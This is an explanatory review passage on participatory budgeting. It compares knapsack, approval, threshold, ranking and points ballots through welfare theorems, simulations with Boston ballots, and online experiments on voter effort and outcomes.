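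Goel and colleagues prove a weaker result for voters who care more about some projects than others, provided that each extra dollar for a project is worth no more than the one before. Such a voter may gain by misreporting, but never needs to leave out a dollar that would win anyway in order to support one they value less. The voter has B votes and the city funds B dollars, so supporting the sure winners still leaves a vote for every remaining dollar in the budget. A k-approval ballot can lack this property. If the city will fund three projects and each voter has two ticks, a voter whose favourite is certain to win may do better by giving both ticks to projects competing for the other two places.

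### When projects are all-or-nothing

Most cities fund a project in full or not at all, and under that rule neither theorem holds exactly. Suppose the budget is 5, projects a and b cost 2 each, and c costs 3. Before the last voter arrives, a, b and c have 15, 11 and 10 ticks. This voter's favourite set is b and c. An honest ballot makes the totals 15, 12 and 11, and the city funds a and b. If the voter ticks a and c instead, b and c tie at 11. If ties go to the more expensive project, the city funds a and c, and the voter's overlap utility rises from 2 to 3.

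Goel and colleagues show that the results still hold "up to the value of one project", the first one that no longer fits. This exception can be very large. Suppose the budget is 100 dollars, ten voters choose a 1-dollar bench, and nine choose a 100-dollar library. The city funds the bench, which leaves too little for the library, and overlap welfare is 10 instead of 900. In Konstancin-Jeziorna, the average project on the 2026 list cost about 5% of the money limit, so one project would usually make much less difference.

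### Value outside the voter's own budget

Benadè and colleagues object that overlap utility assigns zero value to projects that didn't fit within a voter's own budget, although the voter usually gets some utility from them.

In the neighbourhood with four projects, funding A and B loses 38% by the original utilities but nothing by overlap utility. On knapsack ballots, the three majority voters choose A and B and the two minority voters choose B and D. Funding A and B matches all 100,000 dollars of each majority ballot and 40,000 of each minority ballot, or 380,000 in total. Funding B and D would match 320,000, and A and B is the best set by this measure. Overlap utility treats D as worthless to the majority voters, although each would get 20 of their 100 units from it. It also makes A worth one and a half times as much as B to them, because A costs that much more, although they value the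 two almost equally.

The proof of the distortion theorem uses a bad case in which equal-sized groups of voters each choose a different project that costs the whole budget. Under overlap utility, those projects are all equally good, so funding any one of them gives a welfare ratio of 1. The high ratio in the proof comes mainly from the value that voters place on a project they didn't choose.

The objection is strongest for short lists of expensive projects, where voters must leave out projects they want. It matters less for voters who have room for everything but a few marginal projects. In both cases, the welfare theorem is about giving voters as much as possible of what they asked for, and it can't show how they would have valued the alternatives. Goel and colleagues do not claim that knapsack voting produces better outcomes for society.

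They also offer a second argument for the same count that doesn't rely on utilities. Suppose there is a single best budget and every ballot is a noisy guess at it, with each extra dollar of agreement making a ballot about 2.7 times as likely. The dollar-by-dollar count then finds the budget most likely to be the best. This assumption fits a disagreement about which of two crossings would prevent more accidents, but it fits less well when one resident wants a crossing and another wants a skate park, since neither is mistaken.

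### How people judge budgets they didn't choose

When projects can be partly funded and the city spends the whole budget, overlap utility equals the total budget minus half the sum of the project-by-project differences between the voter's proposal and the city's budget. For the third voter above, the differences are 3, 5 and 8, so the utility is 10 − 8 = 2. The model therefore predicts which of two imperfect budgets a person will prefer, and researchers can test that prediction.

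*What Are People's Actual Utility Functions in Budget Aggregation?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2026) tests this model and several others with 67 online polls in one country. Participants from a commercial panel first gave their ideal division of a budget among three to five items, which were mostly ministries such as health, education and defence, and in some polls municipal services. They then answered usually ten or twelve questions, most of which asked them to choose between two budgets that differed from their ideal. Two attention checks included the ideal budget as an option. Of 5,162 completed responses, the researchers kept the 3,239 in which the participant passed both checks.

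Suppose someone's ideal split is 50, 30 and 20. Under overlap utility, a budget of 41, 30 and 29 scores 91 and one of 43, 26 and 31 scores 89, so this person should prefer the first. Under Leontief utility, a rival model, people judge a budget by the item that gets the smallest share of its ideal amount. The second budget is then better, because its smallest share is 86%, compared with 82% in the first.

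The researchers ran ten polls with four items. Each poll compared two of five models, using pairs of budgets on which the two disagreed strongly. Only 42% of the 708 participants followed either model in all ten choices. Four of the polls included the distance measure that matches overlap utility. In those four, 36 of 334 participants always chose as that measure predicts, while 90 always followed the rival model. Relaxing this strict standard to allow one exception added only about a tenth of the participants.

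One reason for the failure is that overlap utility treats a dollar missing from health the same as a dollar missing from defence. Amster and colleagues tested this with 31 people who had given two items the same ideal amount. If overlap utility were right, they wouldn't care which of the two gained at the other's expense, but 16 of them favoured the same item in at least 90% of their choices.

Participants' choices fit a weaker assumption much better, namely that people prefer a budget that is closer to their ideal on some items and no further away on any other. Of 87 participants, 66 preferred such a budget every time, and another 13 did so in nine choices out of ten. A person's ideal budget is thus a good guide to which changes they would welcome but a poor guide to how much each change is worth, which is the information the welfare theorem needs. The polls are indirect evidence about city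 ballots, since dividing money among ministries is a different task from choosing playgrounds with fixed prices.

### Counting projects or counting money

For most real elections, researchers know which projects voters ticked but not the voters' utilities, so they have to decide what a tick is worth. Talmon and Faliszewski set out two common measures in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018). The first counts the funded projects that a voter ticked, and the second adds up what those projects cost. Rey and Maly note that the second is the same as overlap utility when each project is funded either fully or not at all. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* (2023) extends both measures to points. The first becomes the sum of the points a voter gave to the funded projects, and the second multiplies each project's points by its cost before adding them up.

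The choice between counting projects and counting money can reverse which set of projects looks best. Suppose the big project in the earlier list gets 100 ticks and each of the ten small ones gets 99. The budget is 100, which pays for either the big project or all ten small ones at 10 each. If the city counts projects, the small ones give 10 × 99 = 990 and the big one gives 100, so funding the big one loses 90% of the achievable welfare. If it counts money, the big one gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the small ones give 9,900, so funding the big one loses nothing.

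The assumed value of a ticked project also affects how well the greedy rule appears to do. The rule funds projects in order of ticks, which is sensible if value is proportional to cost, because the number of ticks then measures a project's value per dollar. If every ticked project is worth the same, value per dollar is ticks divided by cost, so the rule funds projects in the wrong order.

In the Siedlce district of Gdańsk, the playground and the hedgehog houses received nearly the same number of points. Multiplying each project's points by its cost makes the playground worth about 250 times as much. Rey and Maly see no good reason to assume that a very expensive project and a very cheap one satisfy a voter equally, but they don't think it's sensible to assume that satisfaction correlates perfectly with cost either.

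Under rules that maximise the money spent on ticked projects, a project can also lose its funding by becoming cheaper. Suppose a library and a swimming pool have 1,000 ticks each and the city can afford only one of them. If the library costs 1 million dollars and the pool 900,000, the library gives the higher total and wins. If a contractor then offers to build the same library for 800,000, the pool wins instead. Rey and Maly list this as a general flaw of such rules.

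Brill, Forster and colleagues define a range of utility measures in *Proportionality in Approval-Based Participatory Budgeting* (2023), in which a more expensive project is worth at least as much as a cheaper one, but no more per unit of cost. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025) describes counting projects and counting money as the two extremes of this range. The square root of cost lies between them, and by that measure the ten small projects beat the big one by about three to one. A finding about welfare is more convincing if it holds at both extremes.

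The two measures also give voters unequal weight. When the city counts projects, a resident who uses all 15 of Warsaw's district ticks can get 15 units of utility, while one who ticks three can get only 3. When it counts money, knapsack ballots that use up the whole budget avoid this, because every voter's choices add up to the same amount.

### Exaggerated points and buried rivals

On a points ballot voters state the values themselves, so nobody has to guess what a tick is worth, but voters may not state them honestly. In the neighbourhood with four projects, honest points funded B and D, for a total welfare of 324. Suppose the three majority voters each report 60 for A and 40 for B instead. The totals become A 186, D 160, B 140 and C 14. The greedy rule funds A, skips D because it no longer fits the budget, and funds B. Each majority voter gets 58 units instead of 48, but total welfare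 falls to 200.

Each minority voter could respond by putting all 100 points on D, which would lead A by 200 to 180. But if each majority voter raised A to 70 points, A would win with 210, because the minority has only 200 points in all.

No voter could have done this alone. Two majority voters could, by putting all their points on A, and in a real city campaigners could have the same effect by handing out a leaflet that asks supporters to give all their points to the skate park. Rey and Maly define a rule as strategy-proof if no single voter can ever gain by misreporting. Nobody can in this election, but a single voter can in a close race. If two projects each cost the whole budget, a voter who values them at 60 and 40 never does worse by reporting 100 and 0. If everyone reasons this way, the points ballot collects no more information than a single tick.

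Voters can use similar tactics with the other ballots. The next table shows the same election under the greedy rule, first with honest ballots and then with the majority favoring A and B as strongly as each ballot allows.

| Ballot | Honest result | Welfare | After the majority's tactics | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | B and D | 324 | A and B | 200 |
| Threshold approval, 10 points | B and D | 324 | A and B | 200 |
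| Threshold approval, 50 points | D, then B or C | 324 or 300 | A and B | 200 |
| Ranking by value for money, Borda | B and C | 184 | A and B | 200 |
| 2-approval, knapsack, or ranking by value | A and B | 200 | A and B | 200 |

On the threshold ballots, the majority tick A and B regardless of the instructions. The formats that did best with honest voters lose that advantage, and every format ends with a loss of 38%. This case is extreme because it assumes the majority knows how everyone else will vote and coordinates its votes.

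Tactics can also raise welfare. When the majority rank by value instead of value for money, they gain 8 units each and total welfare rises from 184 to 200. If instead the majority is honest and both minority voters rank C last, below A, then C and D tie at 6 Borda points behind B on the same ballot. If the tie-break favours D, the neighbourhood funds B and D and welfare rises to 324. Voting theorists call it burying when voters rank a rival lower than they honestly would. Burying raises welfare here because the two voters with the most at stake get the outcome they prefer.

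Goel and colleagues say that counting methods based on value-for-money comparisons can't guarantee good incentives. Rankings can if the city accepts a lottery. In Boutilier and colleagues' lottery based on harmonic scores, each place in a voter's ranking adds a fixed amount to a project's chance of winning. Voters therefore do best by ranking honestly, which gives the largest amount to the project they value most, the next largest to their second choice, and so on. The full rule, which mixes this lottery with a uniform one, has the same property, so for a single winner honesty is compatible with distortion close to order √m. A lottery with chances proportional to points would not encourage honest voting, because every point adds the same chance and a voter would put them all on one project.

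Rey and Maly report that even very weak forms of proportionality are incompatible with strategy-proofness, so voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the Method of Equal Shares, which is a proportional rule, a voter who leaves a sure winner off the ballot doesn't pay towards it and has more money left for other projects.

Flanigan and Volić describe research on about 3,000 real elections with ranked ballots. It found that burying rivals and leaving rankings incomplete were not a problem under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, but were a slight weakness of methods based on head-to-head contests. These elections were for public office, and neither method adds up points for each place in the ranking, whereas Kraków's does. A Kraków voter facing hundreds of projects is unlikely to know which ones are near the cut-off,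 so precise tactics would be difficult. Giving the top score to a favourite with a real chance of being funded takes much less information.

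## Simulated voters drawn from real ballots

The distortion theorems assume the most damaging utilities that fit the ballots, while simulations use random ones. Benadè and colleagues took real ballots from Boston, generated random utilities that could have produced them, and worked out how the same voters would have filled in other kinds of ballot. Because the researchers knew the utilities, they could find the best affordable set of projects and measure how much welfare each kind of ballot loses.

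### Finding the least bad set by computer

Most of the methods they compared use the distortion-minimising rule. In the neighbourhood with four projects, one can apply that rule by hand, but ten projects and hundreds of voters need a computer. The deterministic version works like this:

1. List every affordable set that has no room for another project.
2. Pick one of these sets, S, as the one the city might fund, and another, T, as the one it might have missed. Among all utilities consistent with the ballots, find those that make T's welfare as large as possible relative to S's.
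3. Repeat this for every other T. The largest ratio is the worst case for S.
4. Do the same for every S, and fund the set with the smallest worst case.

Step 2 uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the voters' utilities, and the ballots set the constraints. For example, if a voter ranks the playground above the library by value, the playground's utility for that voter must be at least as high as the library's. A knapsack ballot needs far more constraints, because the ticked set must be worth at least as much as every other affordable set. Step 2 maximises the ratio of T's welfare to S's, which the computer can do by rescaling all the utilities so that S has a welfare of 1 and then maximising T's welfare.

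The neighbourhood has five affordable pairs, so the rule needs 20 linear programmes with 20 unknowns each. Ten projects can form up to 252 sets of the kind in step 1, which means up to 63,252 programmes, and with 500 voters each programme has 5,000 unknowns. An eight-core computer still needed only minutes for threshold ballots and rankings by value. Benadè and colleagues add that a city votes only once and could let the calculation run for weeks. The method works for up to about 20 projects, but Warsaw's 138 projects have too many affordable sets to list.

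If the rule may use chance, the computer sets a trial value for the distortion and looks for a lottery that achieves it for a short list of possible utilities. It then searches for other utilities, also consistent with the ballots, under which the lottery's distortion would exceed that value, adds any it finds to the list, and tries again. If no lottery achieves the trial value for everything on the list, the value was too low.

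### Ten methods and two Boston elections

The data are 2,600 4-approval ballots from 2015 and 4,430 knapsack ballots from 2016. Each ballot listed ten projects. For each year, Benadè and colleagues drew ten electorates of 5 voters, eight of 7 and five of 10. They gave each electorate ten random sets of utilities consistent with its real ballots, for a total of 460 over the two years. From these they derived honest ballots in each format, applied the rules using the projects' real costs, and calculated the average welfare ratio.

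They paired four ballot formats with both versions of the distortion-minimising rule. They also tested the greedy rule with knapsack ballots and with 4-approval ballots, because cities use those combinations. The table ranks the ten methods, and rank 1 has the lowest average welfare ratio.

| Ballot | Rule | Both years | 2015 data | 2016 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold approval | Distortion-minimising, deterministic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
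| Ranking by value for money | Distortion-minimising, deterministic | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ranking by value | Distortion-minimising, deterministic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knapsack | Distortion-minimising, deterministic | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ranking by value | Distortion-minimising, lottery | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Threshold approval | Distortion-minimising, lottery | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Ranking by value for money | Distortion-minimising, lottery | 7 | 7 | 7 |
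| Knapsack | Greedy | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Knapsack | Distortion-minimising, lottery | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4-approval | Greedy | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The four methods with a deterministic distortion-minimising rule lost only 2% to 3% of the achievable welfare. Over both years, the difference between any two methods was statistically significant, except between the methods ranked fourth and fifth and between those ranked seventh and eighth.

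Much of this order differs from the order in the worst-case theory. Lotteries have better guarantees than deterministic rules, but here they did worse with every format. Ranking by value for money has no guarantee under a deterministic rule, yet it came second overall and first on the 2016 data. The theorem depends on a case where a bench costs almost nothing and everyone secretly prefers a library. Random utilities combined with Boston's real costs rarely produce such a case.

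Knapsack ballots come last under each version of the distortion-minimising rule when the two years are combined. On the 2015 data alone, though, the deterministic rule did better with knapsack ballots than with either ranking format, so Benadè and colleagues go too far in concluding that knapsack ballots consistently do worse than the other formats.

### How much depends on the invented utilities

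The experiment's design may partly explain the knapsack result. In the 2016 data, all ten sets of utilities drawn for an electorate had to fit the same real knapsack ballots. Apart from ties, each simulated voter therefore submits the same knapsack ballot in every draw, and the deterministic rule funds the same projects each time. Rankings and threshold ballots can change with each draw, but the knapsack ballots contain no information about how the draws differ. On the 2015 data, 4-approval has this handicap instead, and the knapsack ballots do contain some information about each draw. Benadè and colleagues noticed that the greedy rule did much better with knapsack ballots on the 2015 data, and they suggest that the two kinds of source ballot allow very different utilities.

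The loss of 2% to 3% also depends on how the simulated voters were drawn, which the paper describes only as random. If every set of utilities that fits a 4-approval ballot were equally likely, the four ticked projects would hold 74% of a voter's total utility on average, and only about 2% of voters would value one project more than the other nine combined. In the neighbourhood example, two of the five voters put 80 of their 100 points on one project, and such a voter would turn up about once in 200,000 draws. Most ballots don't record preferences that strong, so a simulation with few such voters will show them losing little welfare. A score for a method that ignored the ballots would also help in judging the losses, but all ten methods use them.

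The small electorates also matter because, with only ten voters, chance differences between their utilities can decide which set of projects is best. With all 2,600 voters from 2015, and utilities drawn as just described, these differences would largely cancel out. A voter's utility would average about 0.18 for a ticked project and about 0.04 for an unticked one, so a project's total utility could be estimated almost exactly from its number of ticks. A rule that combined those totals with the projects' costs would lose very little welfare, even though the ballots don't record intensity.

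The last place of 4-approval is weak evidence against the ballot, because Benadè and colleagues tried it only with the greedy rule. Knapsack ballots rose from eighth place to fourth when they replaced the greedy rule with the deterministic distortion-minimising rule. The bad result for 4-approval could therefore come from the ballot, the rule or both.

The researchers chose the threshold for threshold approval using a separate batch of ballots, trying values in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one with the lowest average distortion. They concede that this probably gave the format an advantage, but it can't have been a large one. The best threshold was between 0.075 and 0.15 in more than 80% of the training cases, centred on 0.1. For ten projects, 0.1 is 1/m, the value the deterministic theorem recommends, so a city could have chosen it without any data. A poor choice could have raised distortion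 substantially, since the deterministic rule's average distortion varied widely with the threshold.

The simulated voters also applied the threshold without mistakes. The threshold was fixed, so the result doesn't test the random thresholds that give this format its theoretical advantage. In an early version of the paper, Benadè and colleagues call threshold approval "superior, even in practice". In the abstract of the journal version, they say only that it "performs well in experiments", which fits the evidence better.

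More recent simulations do little to settle the matter because they mostly vary the rule or address a different question. *Participatory budgeting with cumulative votes* (Skowron, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of counting points ballots. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) compares rules for approval ballots, including one that orders projects by ticks divided by cost.

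*Generative AI voting* varies the ballot format. Language models emulated 3,314 real voters choosing among five projects with hypothetical costs, using single-choice, approval and score ballots across 207 simulated elections. But the aim was to find out whether the models' biases and inconsistencies make the collective choice worse, not to measure how much welfare each ballot loses.

### How many ticks to allow

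A city that uses k-approval has to choose k. *Input formats*, a guide on the Method of Equal Shares website, lists limits from three ticks in Milan to 15 in Warsaw's districts. Warsaw allowed only five in 2015, and Paris cut its limit from five to four in 2018. The guide recommends a generous limit so that voters can support everything they like.

Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, treat the choice as a statistical problem. They ask how many voters it takes before the count is likely to show the right winners, meaning those that the same ballot would select with an unlimited number of voters. Suppose a share a of voters would tick the library but not the pool, and a smaller share b would tick the pool but not the library. With N voters, the chance that the pool wrongly finishes ahead is at most e^(−rN), where

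r = −ln(1 − (√a − √b)²)

Garg and colleagues call r the learning rate. Voters who tick both projects, or neither, don't help to separate them.

If each voter has one tick, and 10% tick the library while 8% tick the pool, the formula requires about 4,100 voters to bring the chance of a mistake below 1%. If each voter has three ticks, and 30% tick the library but not the pool while 20% tick the pool but not the library, about 450 voters are enough. Adding ticks eventually stops helping, because more and more voters tick both. When several projects can win, the rate for the whole election is the rate for the winner and loser that are hardest to tell apart.

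The difference can be just as large with real votes. In Boston in 2016, 4,173 online voters ranked their top four projects, and Garg and colleagues used these rankings to simulate k-approval ballots, on which each voter ticks k projects. In random samples of 400 voters, ballots with one tick failed to identify the overall winner 20% of the time. With two or three ticks, the failure rate was 0.1%. Many voters ranked the winner second or third, so their single tick went to another project. Ranking projects takes more effort than ticking them, but in some of the elections it didn't identify the winners with fewer voters.

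Garg and colleagues then looked for the fastest k in 33 sets of rankings, five from participatory budgeting and the rest from sources such as Irish elections and a survey of sushi preferences. They conclude that organisers have set k too low. In the votes they had helped to run, people could usually tick four or five projects, although the city might fund six to ten from a list of 15 to 20. They advise moving towards ticking half the list, and suggest about six ticks when four projects can win from a list of more than ten.

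The direction of this advice is plausible, but the numbers are weakly supported. The regression behind it explains only 27% of the variation in the best k, and 14 of the 33 elections had five candidates. The regression's published coefficients also don't quite produce the recommended figures. For four winners from a list of 10 to 20 projects, they give 4.4 to 5.2 ticks, not six. For six to ten winners from a list of 15 to 20, they give 5.3 to 6.3. These results support allowing about one more tick than organisers usually do, but that is well short of half the list when there are 20 projects.

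Comparing speeds also makes sense only if every k eventually produces the same winners. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that none of their elections fully met this condition, though on average 92% of the top four under one tick were also in the top four under two. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* checks this more broadly by counting the top places in ranking ballots from 31 elections as ticks. It scores how similar the resulting budgets are, from 0 for no projects in common to 1 for the same division of money. The budgets from four and five ticks scored 0.93, but those from one and five scored only 0.76.

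The number of ticks therefore affects which projects a city funds, as well as how many voters it needs for a reliable result. In a vote the size of Gdańsk's, with more than 42,000 people, even the single tick in the library example would give the right order with near certainty. The choice of k then matters because it affects the welfare of the funded set, which can't be determined from learning rates because the model includes neither costs nor the strength of preferences. A skate park that a few residents want badly may win when each voter has one tick and lose when each has five, because other voters use their extra ticks on mildly popular projects. Whether the extra ticks raise or lower welfare depends on how strongly those few residents want the skate park.

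## Experiments that assign voters to different ballots

The Boston simulations used real ballots but invented utilities. In an experiment, researchers can ask people directly how much they value the projects and control who fills in which ballot. Earlier tests on real voters lacked that control. Goel and colleagues found that knapsack voting took little longer than k-approval in city elections, but the voters had just filled in a k-approval ballot and already knew the projects. Giving each person only one ballot, chosen at random, removes that advantage.

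Two online experiments assigned voters to different ballots. Both recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants would not be affected by the projects they chose, so they had little reason to vote tactically and perhaps little reason to think hard.

### Ten items for a desert island

For *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, an unpublished 2018 manuscript, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked more than 1,200 people what they would take to a desert island. Each of the ten items had a weight, and a person could carry up to 65 pounds. The researchers chose an island over a city because answers about a city would depend on where people live. For example, someone whose local park is in good repair would care less about upgrading a park.

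| Item | Weight | Mean points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 29.3 |
| First aid kit | 10 | 14.9 |
| Pocket knife | 5 | 14.8 |
| Map | 8 | 9.5 |
| Compass | 5 | 9.4 |
| Pistol | 30 | 6.7 |
| Mirror | 10 | 5.8 |
| Raincoat | 10 | 5.4 |
| Top coat | 20 | 2.3 |
| Sunglasses | 25 | 1.9 |

In the main part of the study, 720 people were randomly assigned to six groups of 120. Five groups each used a different ballot (5-approval, a threshold set at 10 of 100 points, knapsack, or one of the two rankings). The sixth group divided 100 points among the items. Another 500 people filled in one of the five ballots and also divided points, half starting with the ballot and half with the points. Everyone read a tutorial, passed a quiz on it before voting, and answered questions about their own ballot afterwards.

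To measure welfare, the researchers scored each group's ballots with the points from the sixth group:

1. Draw 60 of the 120 ballots in one format, and use the deterministic distortion-minimising rule to choose a set of items.
2. Draw 60 of the 120 people who divided points, and treat their points as utilities.
3. Compare the welfare of the chosen set for these 60 people with that of their best affordable set.
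4. Do this 1,000 times and average the losses.

The method assumes that the two groups value the items alike on average, which random assignment makes likely with samples of this size. Asking one group for both ballots and points would have avoided that assumption, but the first answer might have changed the second. There were signs of this among the 500 people who did both, whose ballots matched their points far less often when they gave the points first.

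A points ballot has no efficiency loss in this design because the study uses the points to measure welfare. Even if people divided their points carelessly, the study treats the result as their true preferences.

| Ballot | Average efficiency loss | Average time to vote | How well voters felt it captured their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-approval | at most 0.5% | 45 seconds | lowest, with threshold approval |
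| Ranking by value for money | at most 0.5% | nearly 3 minutes | fairly well |
| Threshold approval | in between | between 45 and 96 seconds | lowest, with 5-approval |
| Knapsack | in between | about 70 seconds | in between |
| Ranking by value | 8% | about 70 seconds | highest |
| 100 points | supplies the measure | 96 seconds | not compared |

Every difference in efficiency loss was statistically significant, except the one between 5-approval and ranking by value for money. However, the test treats the 1,000 repetitions as its sample, and they all reuse the same 120 ballots per format. It therefore shows that more repetitions would hardly change the averages, but the order of the formats could still be different with 120 new people or ten other items.

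### An easy list to get right

The best set is the seven lightest items, which together weigh 51 pounds and are worth 89.1 of the 100 mean points. None of the other three fits in the remaining 14 pounds. A group that packed the lightest items first, without asking anyone's opinion, would have lost no welfare.

Choosing the pistol is an easy mistake because it has more points than either the mirror or the raincoat, but both must be left out to make room for it. The pack then weighs 61 pounds and is worth 84.6 points, a loss of 5%. The best set is the seven light items. The second-best set replaces the raincoat with the top coat and loses 3.5%, so an average loss of 0.5%, measured in mean points, means that the rule found the best set in at least six runs out of seven.

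Benadè and colleagues found that value-for-money rankings rarely matched voters' stated utilities but "mysteriously" led to efficient outcomes. A possible explanation is that the seven lightest items on the list also have the most points per pound, so a voter who sorted the items by weight instead of calculating value for money would still have put the right seven at the top.

The 8% loss for rankings by value needs a different explanation. Suppose every voter had ranked the items in the order of the table above, with the pistol sixth. The distortion-minimising rule would compare the worst cases for the two main candidates:

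- If the group packs the seven light items, the worst case is that everyone values the top six items equally and the rest at nothing. The top six would have fitted, and the pack contains only five of them. The welfare ratio is 6/5, or 1.2.
- If the group packs the top six items, including the pistol, the worst case is that everyone values the top eight equally. The seven light items are all among those eight, so the ratio is 7/6, or about 1.17.

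The rule would therefore select the pistol and lose 5%, even if every voter ranked the items correctly. The actual rankings varied, and the average loss was 8%, so the rule must sometimes have selected something worse than the pistol set.

With 5-approval ballots, the same voters would tick the top five items, which leaves room for either the pistol or two lighter items. All unticked items count equally, so the rule selects two lighter items instead of the pistol. Even if one of them were the top coat, the loss would be less than 4%.

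Rankings did worse here although they contain more information. Anyone with honest rankings by value can count each voter's top five choices as approvals and get the 5-approval result. The 8% loss must therefore come from the rule, voters' mistakes or both, and not from information missing in the ballot format. In this example, the rule uses the extra information to guard against a worst case that doesn't occur, whereas Benadè and colleagues attribute the result to the information in the ballots.

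The researchers list their choice of rule as a limitation and suggest testing the greedy rule that cities use. If that rule ranked the items on this list by mean points, it would pack the five favourites and then the pistol, losing 5% even with perfect data on everyone's utilities. Ranking them by points per pound would remove that loss.

They also concede that the island makes voters "a bit too homogeneous". In the neighbourhood with four projects, ballots lost welfare because two residents had far more at stake than the other three. But on an island where nearly everyone wants water, a knife and a first aid kit, the choice of items hardly depends on who cares most. The near-perfect score for 5-approval is good evidence that a few ticks are enough when people broadly agree and the best items are cheap, but it is weak evidence about a city where one district wants a skate park and another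 wants streetlights.

### Did voters fill in the ballots correctly?

Benadè and colleagues checked whether the 500 people who gave both a ballot and points had filled in ballots consistent with their own points. More than half of the 5-approval ballots and more than a third of the knapsack ballots were consistent, while both kinds of ranking ballot did poorly.

The researchers then paired ballots with other participants' points, using each set of points at most once, to find as many consistent pairs as possible. The shares of consistent ballots were close to those for people's own points. This supports the scoring method, because it suggests that one group's utilities can be used in place of another's, and it also shows how alike the participants were.

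The consistency test is much stricter for rankings. If someone gives the top coat 3 points and the sunglasses 2, but ranks the sunglasses higher, the whole ranking counts as inconsistent, even though this person barely wants either item. The same mistake would go unnoticed on a 5-approval ballot. Voters may therefore order the items they care about most correctly even when consistency for rankings is low.

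The knapsack result surprised the researchers because finding the best affordable set can be a hard mathematical problem. But this list made it simple for many people, because anyone with roughly average tastes only had to tick the seven light items.

The 5-approval ballot and the ranking by value were the quickest to learn. The knapsack and threshold ballots took longer, and the ranking by value for money took by far the longest. Voters also rated the ranking by value for money as the hardest to use, and their ratings of the other four ballots did not differ significantly.

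Voters' ratings of how well each format let them express themselves were a poor guide to how much welfare it lost. They rated ranking by value well above every other format, but it lost the most welfare. Almost no welfare was lost under 5-approval, which voters rated lowest along with threshold approval. Ranking by value for money was an exception to this pattern, because voters found it fairly expressive and it also lost almost no welfare.

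### Four elections in an invented city

In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) doubt that the island results apply more widely, partly because one set of items may have been the obvious choice. Their own experiment used an invented city and projects from real participatory budgets. About 1,800 people each voted in one of four elections using one of six ballot formats, with roughly 75 people for each of the 24 combinations.

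Two of the elections had 10 projects and two had 20, all with a budget of 500,000. The projects included a dog park, laptops for a community centre and security cameras for schools. On one of the longer lists, costs ranged from 8,000 for visibility markers for fire hydrants to 320,000 for a public toilet. Each participant received a random home location on a city map that also showed the projects. This gave people a reason to disagree, since a nearby library is worth more to them than one across town.

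The six formats were the five ballots from the island experiment plus a 100-point ballot. According to Rey and Maly, the approval ballot allowed five ticks and the threshold was 10 points. This threshold is the recommended value under the deterministic theorem for ten projects, but for 20 projects the recommended value is 5 points.

It is unclear which ballots displayed project costs. The paper states that only the points and value-for-money ballots did, but voters need to know the costs to fill in a knapsack ballot, so "points" may be a slip for "knapsack". If the points voters did see the costs, some may have given fewer points to expensive projects, which would make their points a less direct measure of value.

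### Time, recall and opinions

Voters were fastest with 5-approval, followed by knapsack and ranking by value. Points and threshold approval took longer, and ranking by value for money was the slowest at every stage. Rey and Maly interpret the same results as showing similar times for all formats except ranking by value for money, with k-approval ahead on every measure "though not by a large margin".

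After voting, participants answered three multiple-choice questions. They had to identify the task they had just done, a project that hadn't been on the list (better parking at the airport), and a project they had supported. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each combination passed. People who had ranked projects passed most often, and those who had divided points failed most often. Fairstein and colleagues take this as further evidence that putting numbers on preferences is hard.

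Rankings did best on this check but poorly on the island study's consistency test, which instead measured whether a ballot matched the voter's utilities. The last recall question also varied by format. Approval voters had to pick out a project they had ticked from three they hadn't, while points voters had to remember which of four projects they had given the most points, which is difficult for someone who gave 12 to one and 11 to another. Some failures may therefore reflect a harder question.

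Threshold approval did not stand out on any measure, although it had a strong guarantee in the randomized theory and came first in the Boston simulations. Voters took longer to complete it than most other ballots. Fairstein and colleagues point to its unfamiliarity and the effort of imagining a fixed total of points before ticking anything.

Voters rated 5-approval as significantly easier than every other format except points. They also thought it captured their preferences best, significantly better than threshold approval, points or ranking by value for money. Voters who used it paid more attention to the map than any other group. The researchers suggest that an easy ballot leaves people more capacity to think about the projects.

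### When the format changes the winners

Fairstein and colleagues next asked how much the format affects which projects win. They counted each tick as 1 and used Borda scores for rankings. For each combination of election and format, they drew 200 samples of 40 ballots and applied both the greedy rule and the Method of Equal Shares to each sample.

Under the greedy rule, the funded projects usually depended on the ballot format, though on one of the longer lists, for example, knapsack and threshold ballots led to the same projects. Under the Method of Equal Shares, most projects either won with every format or lost with every format. The pattern held when the researchers drew only 10, 20 or 30 ballots.

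They also measured how much the result depended on who happened to vote. If a project wins in a share f of the draws, its entropy is

−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f)

This measure is 0 for a project that always wins or never wins, 0.47 for one that wins 90% of the time, and 1 for one that wins half the time. Its average over all projects was generally much lower under the Method of Equal Shares than under the greedy rule. The main exception was knapsack ballots, with which the greedy rule was nearly as stable as the Method of Equal Shares on one short list and one long list.

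The draws give every participant the same chance of voting. In real elections, some groups vote less than others, so a rule that gives the same result when random voters are absent could still give a different one when, say, most tenants don't vote.

Stability is attractive for a city that expects low turnout, but it doesn't guarantee high welfare. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects would be perfectly stable because votes would have no effect on the result. The Method of Equal Shares does use the ballots, but when each tick counts as 1, differences in cost can easily outweigh differences in support. With 40 voters and a budget of 500,000, each voter has 12,500 to spend. If two voters tick the hydrant markers, each supporter pays 4,000. If all 40 tick the public toilet, each supporter pays 8,000. The method therefore funds the markers first, whatever the other 38 voters think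 of them. Changing the ballot format may shift a project's support by a factor of two or three, but the costs on this list differ by a factor of 40.

Fairstein and colleagues noticed that the Method of Equal Shares rarely funded expensive projects. They suspect this comes from treating every ticked project as equally valuable, and they leave open what would happen if value rose with cost. The stability across ballot formats might also weaken under that assumption, because the number of ticks would matter more than the price.

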